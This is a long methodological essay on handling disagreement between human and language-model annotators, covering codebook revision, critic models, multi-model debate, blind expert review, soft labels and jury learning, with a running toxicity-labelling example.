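Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disagreements people can settle through discussion. They recruited 316 US crowdworkers for two tasks. In the more subjective one, workers decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, without a formal definition of sarcasm. In the other, they used an official definition to decide whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

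Workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, and the groups discussed their cases in a text chat over two rounds. Afterwards each worker privately chose a final label or answered "irresolvable". Some people dropped out, so of the 308 groups analysed, 206 had a two-to-one split and 102 had two people who disagreed. A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group ended with the same label.

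Discussion made workers more accurate on the 25 place sentences with known answers. Workers who only looked at a sentence again, or who also saw that others disagreed, did not improve. Those two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 workers, but the result suggests that the arguments helped, rather than the knowledge that others disagreed. Workers said that others had pointed out details they had overlooked, or assumptions they had made that the sentence did not state.

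Groups of workers were less likely to resolve a case when more of their members blamed the disagreement on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. If everyone in a group blamed personal taste, the odds of a resolution were almost 90% lower than if nobody did. After controlling for these reasons, there was no significant difference between the sarcasm task and the places task, so a team can't tell from the type of task alone which disputes it can resolve. But workers gave their reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

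Groups also agreed more often when some members wrote much more than others. On the place sentences, these groups were more likely to agree on the correct answer, so their agreement may not simply mean that one person wore the others down. One clear explanation may be enough to settle an easy case.

The study's test does not rule out groupthink. Two-to-one groups ended with the majority's label about half the time, but the other half includes groups that stayed split, so the result doesn't show that dissenters persuaded majorities as often as majorities persuaded dissenters. Schaekermann and colleagues had also offered workers 50 cents for each case in which the whole group voted for the correct answer. This gave workers a reason to agree, although the correct answer could be "irresolvable".

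Adding a model to the discussion brings further problems. People tend to adopt a model's suggestions, as happened in the experiment with GPT-4's "suggested tags", and models tend to adopt views that a user states, which researchers call sycophancy. A team can reduce both effects by having the person and the model exchange written reasons instead of chatting live. The person reads the model's reason without knowing its source, and the model gets the person's reason in a fresh session that does not mention whose it is. Both then choose a final label, with "irresolvable" as an option.

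### Revising the codebook

Discussion may settle how to label one comment, but a new rule can settle every similar comment. Sometimes people have already been following the rule without writing it down. *Qualitative coding schemes meet language models* (Fusaroli, 2026), notes from a two-day course at Aarhus University in November 2026, describes using models to find such unwritten rules. Seventeen participants used models to annotate conversational repair, which happens when a listener signals trouble and the speaker tries to fix it. The conversations were between autistic and non-autistic children and their caregivers.

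Fusaroli considers a model to be a good "sparring partner" if it applies a codebook literally. Its disagreements with people can expose an unwritten rule, a gap in the scheme or a case that cannot be decided from the text. A team can write down the rule or fill the gap, so only the undecidable case is a candidate for irreconcilable disagreement.

These are a teacher's reflections, not a measured result. A model can also disagree because it is bad at the task. Ngo, Rollet and colleagues found in *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation* that models agreed only weakly with people about repair in two collections of conversations, particularly when the models had to recognise a signal of trouble. A disagreement is a good reason to reread the codebook, but it doesn't prove that the codebook has a gap.

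*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of turning disagreements into better rules. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook for 29 teaching moves in mathematics tutoring. The researchers had six models apply its earliest version to 6,595 tutor utterances and looked for strong disagreements among the models. They had another model revise the codebook with different kinds of help from the experts. Finally, the six models used each codebook to label 4,032 other utterances, which the experts had already labelled by consensus.

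| Codebook | Time per expert | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Revised by a model, then checked by the experts | 53 minutes | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Revised from the experts' answers to questions about the disagreements | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Revised from the experts' labels and reasons for 120 disputed utterances | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
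| The experts' own version after six months | About 300 hours, including annotation | 57.8% |

He, Zhou and their co-authors suggest that without the experts' labels and reasons, the model could only guess which side of a boundary the experts wanted. Having the experts check a finished revision helped much less, perhaps because they had to react to the model's guesses instead of deciding the cases themselves.

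The three hours are a little misleading, because the experts had already worked on the material for six months. The accuracy figures also use the experts' own labels as the standard, so they measure how well a codebook conveys these two people's judgement. When the rules changed, the experts did not revisit labels they had already agreed on, so their final codebook may have lost points for contradicting earlier labels.

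When the two experts could not agree on an utterance, they set it aside and returned to it with a later version of the codebook until they reached consensus. Some of these cases surely needed a clearer rule. Others may have supported two readings, but someone who sees only the final labels can't tell them from cases the experts agreed on immediately. The experts did give 6.1% of the utterances more than one label, but the accuracy scores used only the first label.

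A new rule can end a dispute without being right, so it should follow from the purpose of the label. If a gaming platform bans insults regardless of intent, its codebook can reasonably drop the exception for teasing. If the platform wants to find comments that hurt people, the same change would only hide the difficulty of deciding which teasing is hurtful. It helps if someone who doesn't know which side the rule favours writes its justification, and new annotators then test the rule on new comments.

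*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a sensible order of work. The researchers used about 50 pilot items to find and fix problems in the guidelines, then had five people label each item. They treat the remaining disagreements as meaningful, partly because all five people chose different labels on only about 1% of items. That argument is weak because five people choosing at random from five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time, and an unclear rule is more likely to split people between two labels than to scatter them across five.

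### A second model as critic

Once a rule exists, a team can ask another model to check whether labels follow it. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software. In them, members discussed whether projects had succeeded after a probationary period. GPT-4o, now an old model, labelled each email for six themes, such as the quality of a project's mentoring.

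A researcher checked 60 of the model's positive labels for each theme and rejected between 8% and 53% of them, depending on the theme. Some labels violated the theme's definition. Others were on emails that discussed a criterion without applying it to the project, such as an email about whether a licensing rule exists.

The researchers wrote these errors into instructions for a critic, a separate call to the same model. The critic reread each positive label and the original reason for it, and could withdraw the label. F1 rose by 0.04 to 0.25 on all four themes where they used the critic. The largest gain was on mentoring, from 0.55 to 0.79.

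The critic also rejected valid labels. On mentoring, about a fifth of the labels it rejected were correct. It tended to reject a label if any part of the reason was faulty, even when another part justified the label. The researchers therefore added, and then repeated, an instruction to keep the label if at least one valid reason remained. A critic for toxicity labels would need a similar instruction, since it should find labels that nobody could defend under the codebook, not replace every label with its own first choice.

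The error analysis also led Dunivin and colleagues to tighten the rules for human coders and correct some of the gold labels. Emails that merely debated a criterion had seemed rare in the small development set but were common among the model's positive labels, so part of the apparent model error came from a weakness in the original codebook. The researchers add that people can miss relevant passages in long texts, in which case the project should consider correcting the human label.

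The reported gains probably overstate how much the critic helped. The final test used the tightened rule, which was reflected in the critic's instructions but apparently not in the first model's. The test also reused the labels that the researchers had studied when they wrote the critic's instructions. The person who checked the labels had read the model's reasons, and the paper acknowledges that this may have influenced the verdicts.

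A critic that reviews only positive labels can also bias a dataset in one direction. In the game example, it could change "toxic" to "non-toxic" but never the reverse. If the codebook doesn't say whether the target's reaction matters, the critic has no rule to apply, so its verdict is one more model reading.

### Models that discuss until they agree

In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o-mini imitate a pair of human coders. Each copy decided whether a code was present, absent or "undecidable" in texts from education, law, sociology and medicine. The two then discussed their disagreements for up to three rounds. If they agreed, they wrote a rule for similar cases. If not, they marked the case "disagreed". They then labelled everything again using the discussions and new rules.

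The coders' agreement with each other was above 0.85 for every code, but their F1 against the datasets' existing labels averaged only 0.68 and fell as low as 0.31. Some of those labels may be wrong, but two copies of one model will often agree even when both are wrong.

Codes with longer debates and fewer settled disputes had somewhat higher accuracy after the discussions. Kim and Mitchell suggest that arguing about borderline cases clarifies what a code covers. That may be true, but the relationships were weak and the researchers did not vary the amount of debate experimentally. Accuracy also improved more on codes where fewer conflicts remained after the second labelling, so an unresolved debate does not show that either label is correct.

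It also does not show that the dispute is irreconcilable. In one debate, one coder called "what about negative harmony" a rhetorical question, the other called it a genuine inquiry, and both mostly repeated themselves. A rule on whether such prompts count as questions would probably settle it. Kim and Mitchell observe that the models asked far fewer clarifying questions than people do, so three rounds of debate may end before the models identify what they disagree about.

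Different models also converge quickly. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct. The models first answered independently, then went through three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and short extracts from their reasons. On the 291 pieces with usable answers throughout, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved towards the majority the models had been shown.

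Shu then tested how much of this convergence depended on the arguments:

| What the models saw before judging again | Share of the full debate's rise in unanimity |
|---|---|
| The other models' verdicts, without reasons | 91.5% |
| Nothing from other models | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 69% |

Most of the convergence happened when models simply judged the same code again, and the reasons added little. So if a model changes its toxicity label on a second look, that alone is weak evidence that the original label was a mistake. A team can compare the new label with several fresh runs of the original prompt and check whether the model identifies a specific mistake.

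At least one model had dissented on two thirds of the panel's errors before the debate, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous. These figures come from relatively easy cases, because models more often gave unusable answers on contested ones. Judgments about code also have a correct answer, unlike many toxicity labels. But if models drop a correct minority view this readily when tests could prove it right, their unanimity about a comment is poor evidence that the comment has only one valid reading.

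Other research gives little reason to prefer debate. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a finding that debate was no more accurate than independent answers combined in the same way. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) warns that debate can amplify the models' existing biases, and suggests mixing different kinds of model. Shu's panel was already mixed, though, so variety alone does not prevent convergence. A team that wants arguments from several models can still collect them, but it should count the labels the models gave before the debate.

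### Asking an expert

An expert can end any dispute by choosing a label. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested whether an expert who did not know where the labels came from would choose human labels over a model's. Three trained human coders and five models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5) labelled 2,560 messages that educators had sent to an AI platform for schools. They used a codebook of 72 codes and could apply several to one message.

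Jaccard similarity was 0.52 between human coders but only 0.30 between humans and models, so by the usual standard the models had done worse. An education researcher with teaching experience, who had not taken part in the coding, then compared 855 pairs of label sets without knowing who or what had produced them. The researcher could prefer either set, or judge both or neither adequate.

Of these pairs, 555 compared a human label with a model label, and the expert preferred one of the two in 515 of them. The expert chose the human label 265 times (51.5%) and the model label 250 times (48.5%), a difference that chance could easily explain. So the lower agreement between people and models did not mean that this expert thought the models' labels were worse.

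The overall result depends on which models the researchers included. Claude Opus won 58.8% of its decisive comparisons with people and Claude Haiku only 37.3%. Without Haiku and GPT-4o, the two weakest, the models would have won 55%. The individual codes also varied greatly. Whenever only one of the two sets contained a code, the researchers recorded whether the expert had favoured its inclusion:

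| Code | Expert favoured it when a person applied it | Expert favoured it when a model applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered Scaffolding | 86% | 27% |
| Generate Summative Assessments | 75% | 21% |
| Inquiry and Deep Questions | 23% | 65% |
| ELA (English language arts) Skills Development | 30% | 61% |

Tiered Scaffolding concerns support for students at different levels. Liu and colleagues think the models applied it too freely because it requires inferring a teacher's intention from the context. On Inquiry and Deep Questions, the expert more often favoured the models, which had applied the code where people had not. (The paper also uses these results to divide codes between people and models.)

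Discussion can mislead coders, as may have happened with the English language arts code. The human coders held three rounds of calibration, in which they compared labels and settled borderline cases. They agreed fairly well on this code, at 0.48, yet the expert more often sided with the models. The discussions may have led them to read the code too narrowly. Or the coders may have had good reasons for the narrow reading that the expert, who was not part of those discussions, did not know.

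A second expert might have resolved that question, but the study had only one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might side with the human coders, and that results from one codebook and one dataset may not apply elsewhere. Individual codes also had few contested pairs, with a median of 18. If an expert favours a code in 12 of 18 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 84%. The expert also chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could win or lose because of the others in its set.

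The near-even split also doesn't show that both readings were valid. The result would be the same if only the people were right on half of the messages and only the models on the other half, or if the expert had guessed. The "both adequate" answer is more relevant, and the expert gave it for only 27 of the 855 pairs. But this doesn't show that the losing set was usually wrong, because someone can prefer one of two acceptable answers. A project looking for valid alternatives should ask the expert whether each label is defensible on its own, and why.

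The blind comparison is still worth copying. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, by contrast, the two adjudicators first judged the disputed items independently, but then reviewed the models' predictions together before choosing the final labels. Both were study authors, and neither had experience in the datasets' subjects.

An expert's authority also depends on what the label records. The person who wrote a platform's rule on insults can say whether the rule was meant to cover teasing. But if the label records what regular players think, an expert on online abuse has no right to overrule them.

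### A stopping rule

A team should continue only while the next step could add a fact, a rule or an argument that one side has not considered. Asking the same question again, or adding models until a majority forms, puts pressure on a label without adding any information. Before calling a disagreement irreconcilable, the team should have made these checks:

1. **The target.** The team has decided what the label records. If it records a population's view, the team should test the model's label against more people's labels instead of trying to reconcile the two.
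2. **Slips.** The person and the model each keep their label on a second look, before either sees the other's reason. Fresh runs show that the model's label is stable.
3. **Materials.** Both sides had the same codebook and context, and the team has looked for any missing context that could decide the case.
4. **The concept.** The model's labels change when a relevant definition changes, and tests of its stated reason support that reason.
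5. **The rule.** The team has tried to clarify the codebook, and new annotators have tested the revision. Any further rule would choose between the readings without a justification in the purpose of the label.
6. **The reasons.** Each side has considered the other's best argument once and then chosen a final label privately, with the option to answer "irresolvable".
7. **Outside support.** At least two reviewers who don't know the source of either label find both defensible. Some new annotators also reach each reading without seeing the model's answer.

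If a label fails one of these checks, the team should correct the problem and try again. If the team runs out of time or money, it should call the disagreement *unresolved* and say which checks are missing. A formula that attributes part of a model's error rate to the task and the rest to the model can't replace those checks.

A large project could apply the seven checks to a random sample of its disagreements, estimate what share is irreconcilable, and mark those outside the sample as unresolved. It should choose the number of reviewers and new annotators in advance, so that nobody can keep recruiting until they get the answer they prefer.

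The record should let an outsider follow the dispute without having to trust the team's conclusion. For the game comment, it might look like this:

| What to record | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Item and materials | "You are awful at this", the full chat and version 3 of the codebook |
| Target | Definition: does the rule on insults apply? |
| First labels | Person: toxic. Model: non-toxic in ten of ten runs, with its exact identifier, prompt and date |
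| First reasons | Person: the target stopped replying. Model: the speaker had just made a joke, and the rule exempts friendly teasing |
| What the team tried | It added earlier chats between the two players and defined "friendly" as teasing that both players normally join in |
| What changed | Neither label. The person accepted that the players often tease each other but thought this remark went too far |
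| Concept check | The model's label became toxic without the exception and without the joke |
| Outside review | Two reviewers found both labels defensible. Of ten new annotators, six chose toxic and four chose non-toxic |
| Status | Irreconcilable under version 3 |
| Reason to reopen | A new rule on whether the target's reaction matters, or a later message in which the target explains the silence |

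## Choosing what to do with labels that stay disputed

The record for "you are awful at this" ends with the status "irreconcilable under version 3", but the project still has to put something in the dataset's label column, and the platform still has to hide the comment or leave it up. The project can make these decisions separately, storing the whole disagreement in the dataset while acting on a single label.

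### Ways to record the disagreement

A project should almost always keep human and model labels in separate fields. This preserves all the information and lets later researchers calculate human agreement without the model's labels. But anyone who trains a classifier on the data still has to combine the fields somehow, and many will take a majority vote without reading the documentation. The project should therefore publish the rule it recommends for combining them.

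A soft label records the share of human annotators who chose each label. The ten new annotators split six to four on the game comment, so its soft label is 60% toxic and 40% non-toxic. Soft labels suit research on opinion, but they do not show who chose which label, and people are tempted to reduce them to an average. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, give an example from a competition on predicting human disagreement. Four people rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. They chose −3, −1, 4 and 5, and the average of 1.25 represents none of their views.

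A response set records that "toxic" and "non-toxic" are both reasonable, without weighting them, say, 60% and 40%. But it treats a reading held by almost everyone the same as one that a single careful reader found. It also depends on annotators not ticking every box to be safe.

Some projects add an "indeterminate" label. It is accurate when the codebook doesn't determine which label applies, and it makes disputed items easy to find. But annotators under time pressure will also use it for items that are merely difficult, much as some crowdworkers used "no direct relation" for hard pairs of sentences. One remedy is to let only the review team apply it, after the item has been through all the checks. Even then, a classifier trained on "indeterminate" items may learn little, because the items have nothing in common except that people could not agree on them.

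Splitting the category works well when both sides agree on a comment's features and disagree only about what to call them. The project could replace "toxic" with "insults a player's skill" and "expresses hostility". Everyone would probably apply the first label to the game comment, but the dispute might move to the second, and each new category would have fewer examples than the old one. The platform would still have to decide which combination of labels should lead it to hide a comment.

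### Ways to reach a decision

Labelling by group shows whose reading each label represents. The game comment might be labelled "non-toxic" for regular players and "toxic" for players who have faced serious abuse. This keeps a minority view that would be lost in a majority vote, but it can make a group look more united than it is.

A named authority can also decide a disputed label. If the platform's head of policy rules that teasing stops being friendly once the target goes quiet, moderators can apply that rule to later comments, and users know whom to challenge. But if the project stores only the ruling, the item looks as if nobody disputed it, so the record should also include the original labels, the person's role, the date and the reason.

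Sending disputed items to people makes sense when a wrong decision could do serious harm, such as a permanent ban. A moderator can consider the history between two players, which a fixed label leaves out. But careful readers have already disagreed about the comment, so the outcome may depend on which moderator is working that day. The project should check this by occasionally sending the same case to two moderators.

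Finally, a project can exclude disputed items from its gold set. This is reasonable when testing whether a model applies clear rules, since marking either answer wrong would be arbitrary. But it makes the test easier, and the score no longer measures performance on the full task. Which items look disputed also depends on who labeled them. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) cites a study that collected 100 new labels for each sentence pair in a set. The new majority label differed from the original on 22% of the pairs.

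In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) kept the questions people disagreed on but scored models differently on them. They used five questions about 300 TikTok posts related to a state election in Saxony. People agreed well on whether a post was political (0.81) or about Saxony (0.74), so they scored models against the majority label on those questions. Agreement was lower on whether a post was intolerant (0.48) and on two questions about entertainment, so for those they measured how close a model came to the split in people's answers.

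The medium and largest versions of the Gemma 3 model did equally well on political content, with an F1 of 0.95. On intolerance, the largest version was much further from the human split, at a distance of 0.31 compared with 0.17 for the medium version. A test limited to the questions with high agreement would not have shown this difference. Ruiz and his co-authors grouped whole questions by agreement, rather than individual posts, so their contested group also includes many easy posts. A project with enough labels per item could group the items instead.

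The best option depends on what the label records:

| Option | A population's view | Whether a definition applies | The readings a text supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fields | Yes, with the model's label as a forecast | Yes, with the model's label as an argument about the rule | Yes, with the model's label as a proposed reading |
| Soft label | Best choice, given enough people | Weak, because a 60/40 split does not settle what a rule means | Weak, because a rare reading can still be sound |
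| Response set | Useful for learning what people would accept | Useful if the rule leaves two labels open | Best choice |
| "Indeterminate" label | Poor, because the division is itself the finding | Good until someone extends the rule | Poor, because it hides what the readings are |
| Split category | Possible, but people must answer the new questions | Good if the codebook has merged two ideas | Good if the readings concern different features |
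| Label by group | Good if each group is large enough | Only if the rule refers to a group's view | Can reveal a reading that others missed |
| Named authority | Poor, because nobody can rule on what others think | Best choice if the authority owns the rule | Poor, because a ruling does not remove a reading |
| Send to people | Useful as a larger sample | Good when mistakes are costly | Good for checking a reading that a model proposed |
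| Exclude from gold set | Poor, because it removes real division | Acceptable in a test of clear cases, if reported | Poor, because it removes the items of most interest |

### Why a model should not be an extra voter

Letting the models vote along with the people can reverse the people's majority. Suppose three players label a comment and split two to one for "not toxic". If the team then adds five models that all label it "toxic", the combined vote is six to two for "toxic".

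| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 1 | 2 |
| Five models | 5 | 0 |
| All eight | 6 | 2 |

Adding the five models flipped the majority, which now has six of eight votes (75%), compared with two of three (67%) for the human majority. If the models learned much the same idea of toxicity from much the same text, the new majority is less secure than it looks, because the team has counted one reading five times. Counting that reading once would produce a two-all tie, so the result depends on how many models the team decided to run.

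Under a standard formula, n voters whose errors correlate at r provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.8, the five models are equivalent to 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2, independent voters.

Adding still more models hardly helps. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, divide the expected squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

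error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

V is how much a single estimate varies around its usual value, and γ (gamma) is the correlation between the errors. Only the last part shrinks as k grows. If every model treats insults about skill as toxic when most players do not, that mistake is part of the bias, and using a hundred models would not remove it. When Amin and colleagues combined models from different companies to estimate people's views, the error fell slightly, but the combinations were often less accurate than the best single model.

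Models seem to share readings in practice. In the study of teachers' messages by Liu and colleagues, the overlap between pairs of models was between 0.37 and 0.68, compared with an average of 0.30 between models and people. When all five models gave a message the same code, human coders had also applied it 63% of the time, compared with 12% when only one model applied the code. Agreement among models is therefore informative, but people had not chosen the code in more than a third of the unanimous cases.

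The reverse figure matters more for voting. No model applied 32% of the codes that people had assigned. In a panel of three people and five models, those codes would lose by at least five votes to three, even if all three people chose them. (This does not make the human codes correct, since the blind expert in that study preferred human and model labels about equally often.)

People's errors can correlate too, especially if they had the same training. But if the label records what players think, the project wants to measure their answers, not the model's. The model's disagreement is more useful as a reason to ask more players. If the next 20 also lean towards "not toxic", the team has learned that the model reads the message differently from players. If they lean towards "toxic", the first three were unrepresentative.

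### Choosing whose readings count

Even if models are left out of the vote, someone must still decide which people to include. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Jury Learning* that groups in society may have "irreconcilable disagreements about ground truth labels", and that a majority vote resolves them without anyone deciding whose view should prevail. They also considered soft labels insufficient, because a decision-maker needs to know who disagrees and why.

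Their method lets a moderator make that choice openly:

1. A system learns to predict how each individual annotator in a dataset would label a new comment, much as a film site predicts how a particular viewer would rate a film.
2. The moderator specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four racial groups.
3. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their labels and combines the results into a verdict.
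4. The moderator can see how the predicted jurors voted, how many similar juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for classifying toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors that the dataset would have produced by default. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings had an average error of 0.62, against 1.05 for a conventional classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. Its error on the combined labels was also lower (0.27 against 0.41).

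The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but it doesn't show which jury is right. The jurors are also only predictions of how people would label a comment those people never see. The share of non-binary jurors grew 31.5 times, so it must have started at about 3% or less, and the predictions for those jurors probably relied on relatively few annotators. If those annotators had unusual labeling habits, the jury would repeat them in every case.

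Jury learning also requires information about annotators that many datasets lack. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that needs only an anonymous number for each annotator. The method calculates how often each pair of annotators agreed on the texts they both labelled, then groups people with similar labelling habits. The number of groups equals the smallest number of labels that any text received, usually three. Each text gets a separate label for each group, and a classifier learns to predict these labels.

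Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In many of them, the same three to five people had labelled everything, so each person became a group. Grouping made a difference on 15 datasets. When the researchers trained a classifier for each group and combined their predictions by vote, they got better results than with one classifier per annotator on 11 of the 15. The group method also beat a classifier trained on majority labels on 11 of the 15.

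One of the largest gains was on sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, where *macro-F1* (the average F1 across the labels) rose from 23.5 with majority labels to 51.4 with groups. One of the 11 annotators had labelled 7,982 texts and another only 676, so combining annotators gave the classifiers more to learn from. But some of the gain seems to come from comparison with classifiers that had learned almost nothing. Since 55% of the Pidgin texts were negative, a classifier that labelled every text negative would score about 24. On Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-label classifier scored 26.5, exactly what it would get by labelling every text neutral.

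A larger problem for preserving disagreement is that Belay and colleagues combined the groups' predicted labels by majority vote and compared the result with majority-vote gold labels. Their experiment therefore shows that grouping can help predict the majority label, but not that it represents the minority better. The grouping method will also produce three groups when set to produce three, even if the annotators have only one perspective or seven. Project staff could use the groups to find players who consistently treat skill insults as harmless, but they would have to read those players' reasons to learn whether the players share a view or are just using the same shortcut to label.

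### Deciding which labels need people

Few projects can send every disputed item to people, so some researchers try to identify where human labels are most valuable. Liu and colleagues did this for whole codes, using both the overlap between people and models and the blind expert's preferences:

| Type of code | Number | What the evidence showed | Who would label it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable | 6 | Overlap above 0.40, and the expert supported the models at least about as often as people | A model, with light review for two of the codes |
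| Model-assisted | 16 | Overlap of 0.20 to 0.40, with adequate support from the expert | A model when its confidence is high, otherwise a person |
| Model-preferred | 12 | Low overlap, but the expert favoured the models | A model |
| Human-required | 15 | The expert supported people two to five times as often | People |

This allocation is better than giving a model every code or none, and better than relying on agreement alone, which would not have given models the 12 model-preferred codes. But the four types cover only 49 of the 72 codes, and the allocation is weakened by relying on one expert and few disputed cases per code. Unit Planning, for example, counts as automatable, but the expert saw only three disputed cases in which a person had applied it.

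The rule for model-assisted codes also depends on how each model reports confidence. Claude Opus's labels matched human ones 17% of the time at its lowest confidence and 83% at 0.9 or above. GPT-4o never reported confidence above 0.9, so requiring confidence above that level would send all its labels to people. Gemini Flash's confidence was nearly uninformative between 0.5 and 0.9. These figures measure agreement with human coders, which Liu and colleagues consider an inadequate standard, so a project should also ask an independent expert to check a sample of high-confidence labels.

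If only a model applies a code, nobody will see new disagreements about it, so people should keep labelling a random sample, even for codes that can be automated.

In *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment*, Liyanarachchi, Tran and colleagues (2026) tried to choose between people and models for each item. Three doctoral students and three older models rated 652 lines from 50 songs for how pleasant and how intense the emotion was. The students differed most over ambiguous lines, such as "This is how you remind me of what I really am". The researchers combined the ratings of each line into a weighted consensus and treated the rater closest to it as the best annotator. They then trained classifiers to predict whether the best annotator would be a person or a model, using features such as the line's length, its complexity and how much the raters disagreed.

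The most accurate classifier was right on 67% of the test lines, while always choosing a model would have been right on 52%. It correctly assigned 85% of the lines that suited a model but only 48% of those that suited a person. Another version correctly assigned 80% of the lines for people but only 47% of those for models. A project looking for disputed readings should prefer that version, because a missed dispute may never be discovered, whereas an unnecessary human label just costs some money.

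The definition of "best" is also a poor fit for subjective work. If only one student hears irony in a line, that student will be far from the consensus, so the method will not choose them, even if the irony is there. The method also uses disagreement among the human raters as an input, which a project cannot know for a new line until people have rated it.

Liyanarachchi and colleagues estimate that people would need to label about 26% of lines, which would cut the cost of human labour by 70%. They estimate that labelling all 42,000 lines by hand would cost 87,500 Australian dollars. At their stated speed and wage, however, three ratings per line would cost only 26,250 dollars, so the system would save less money than it appears to. After they trained a Llama model on 100 of the combined labels, the system sent 15.4% fewer cases to people. This saves work but does not show that the remaining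 cases became less ambiguous.

### Asking models to predict how people divide

A model could estimate what percentage of players would call the comment toxic instead of choosing a label itself. The project can then check the estimate against players' actual answers. This is a better use of a model than counting it as a voter.

Amin and colleagues offer evidence for using models to estimate a group's views. They used 120 online comments, each of which at least 50 people from a given group had judged for themselves, and treated the average of those judgements as the group's true view. Other people and several models then estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. For every group, a single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate. For women's views, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's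 own judgements.

This is possible because a single yes-or-no answer is a very rough estimate of a group's opinion. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, an estimate based on one woman's answer is either 100% or 0%. The average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and averaging the answers of k women reduces it to 0.21 / k. A model's estimate is better whenever its squared bias plus its variance is less than 0.21 / k.

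By the same calculation, an estimate from three to five answers is typically off by 20 to 26 percentage points when opinion on a comment splits 70/30. A model that is only as accurate as that could easily estimate 50% or 90% when the true figure is 70%. That may be good enough to decide which comments need more human labels, but not to report how women divide on one comment.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. On a separate dataset about chatbot safety, the model's error grew as the group became more specific and was generally larger for less common groups. People were better than most models at predicting where men and non-binary people would differ. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, because the model shifted from estimating people's answers to applying a rule about toxicity. Some decisions also need the participation of the people they affect,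 however accurate the forecast.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* offers a similar explanation for its finding that models trained to reason towards checkable answers predict disagreement poorly. The researchers read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and an ordinary one gave different forecasts. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines and treated them as applying the same way for everyone, while the ordinary model took people's different backgrounds into account. Applying the guidelines uniformly is a weakness when forecasting opinion, though it would be a strength if the label recorded whether a definition applied.

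The study also tested models on up to 200 contested items per dataset, where between a third and a half of annotators had chosen the minority label. On these items, a fixed guess of 50% is wrong by at most 16.7 percentage points. The average error across the prompted models was between 19 and 29 points in every set-up, which is worse than the fixed guess. The fixed guess has the advantage of being designed for contested items, but the models' estimates failed to reflect that these items were contested.

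In more than 90% of comparisons, asking a model directly for a percentage worked better than running it ten times and counting its labels. Human data helped on some tasks. On a random sample of posts from the social network Gab, a small classifier trained on thousands of human labels identified divisive posts better than the best prompted model, with a correlation of 0.55 against 0.46. Another small classifier had probably learned to predict a near-even split for everything. Its forecasts came within 9 points of the human split on contested chatbot answers, but on a random sample they had almost no correlation (0.003) with how much people disagreed.

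Telling a model to consider several perspectives is not enough either. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the Gap* with four small open models on hateful, offensive and abusive language. The instruction improved predictions of the combined label, but the models struggled to reproduce individual differences. Even when given examples, they often failed to capture the full range of human judgements.

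The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition asked for more detailed predictions. In one task, systems predicted the soft label for each item, and in the other, they predicted which label each annotator had chosen. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, and 15 teams submitted predictions.

Several teams predicted how individual annotators would label an item and built soft labels from those predictions, as jury learning does. One trained a language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then gave it as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. Another added age, gender, nationality and ethnicity, and found that nationality and ethnicity helped most. A third collected several answers from the same model and found that averaging and voting improved its predictions, but choosing the best answer,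 a technique that works in mathematics, did not. These systems are promising where the same annotators will label more items, but less useful for predicting the views of players who have never labelled anything.

*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, May 2026) describes training a model to match its confidence to the share of annotators who chose the same label. The model gives a label, a reason and a confidence score. If 60% of annotators call a comment offensive and the model labels it offensive with 90% confidence, the gap of 0.3 reduces its confidence reward to 0.7. At 60% confidence, it would earn the full reward of 1. A second reward favours reasons that mention why people might disagree, especially on contested items.

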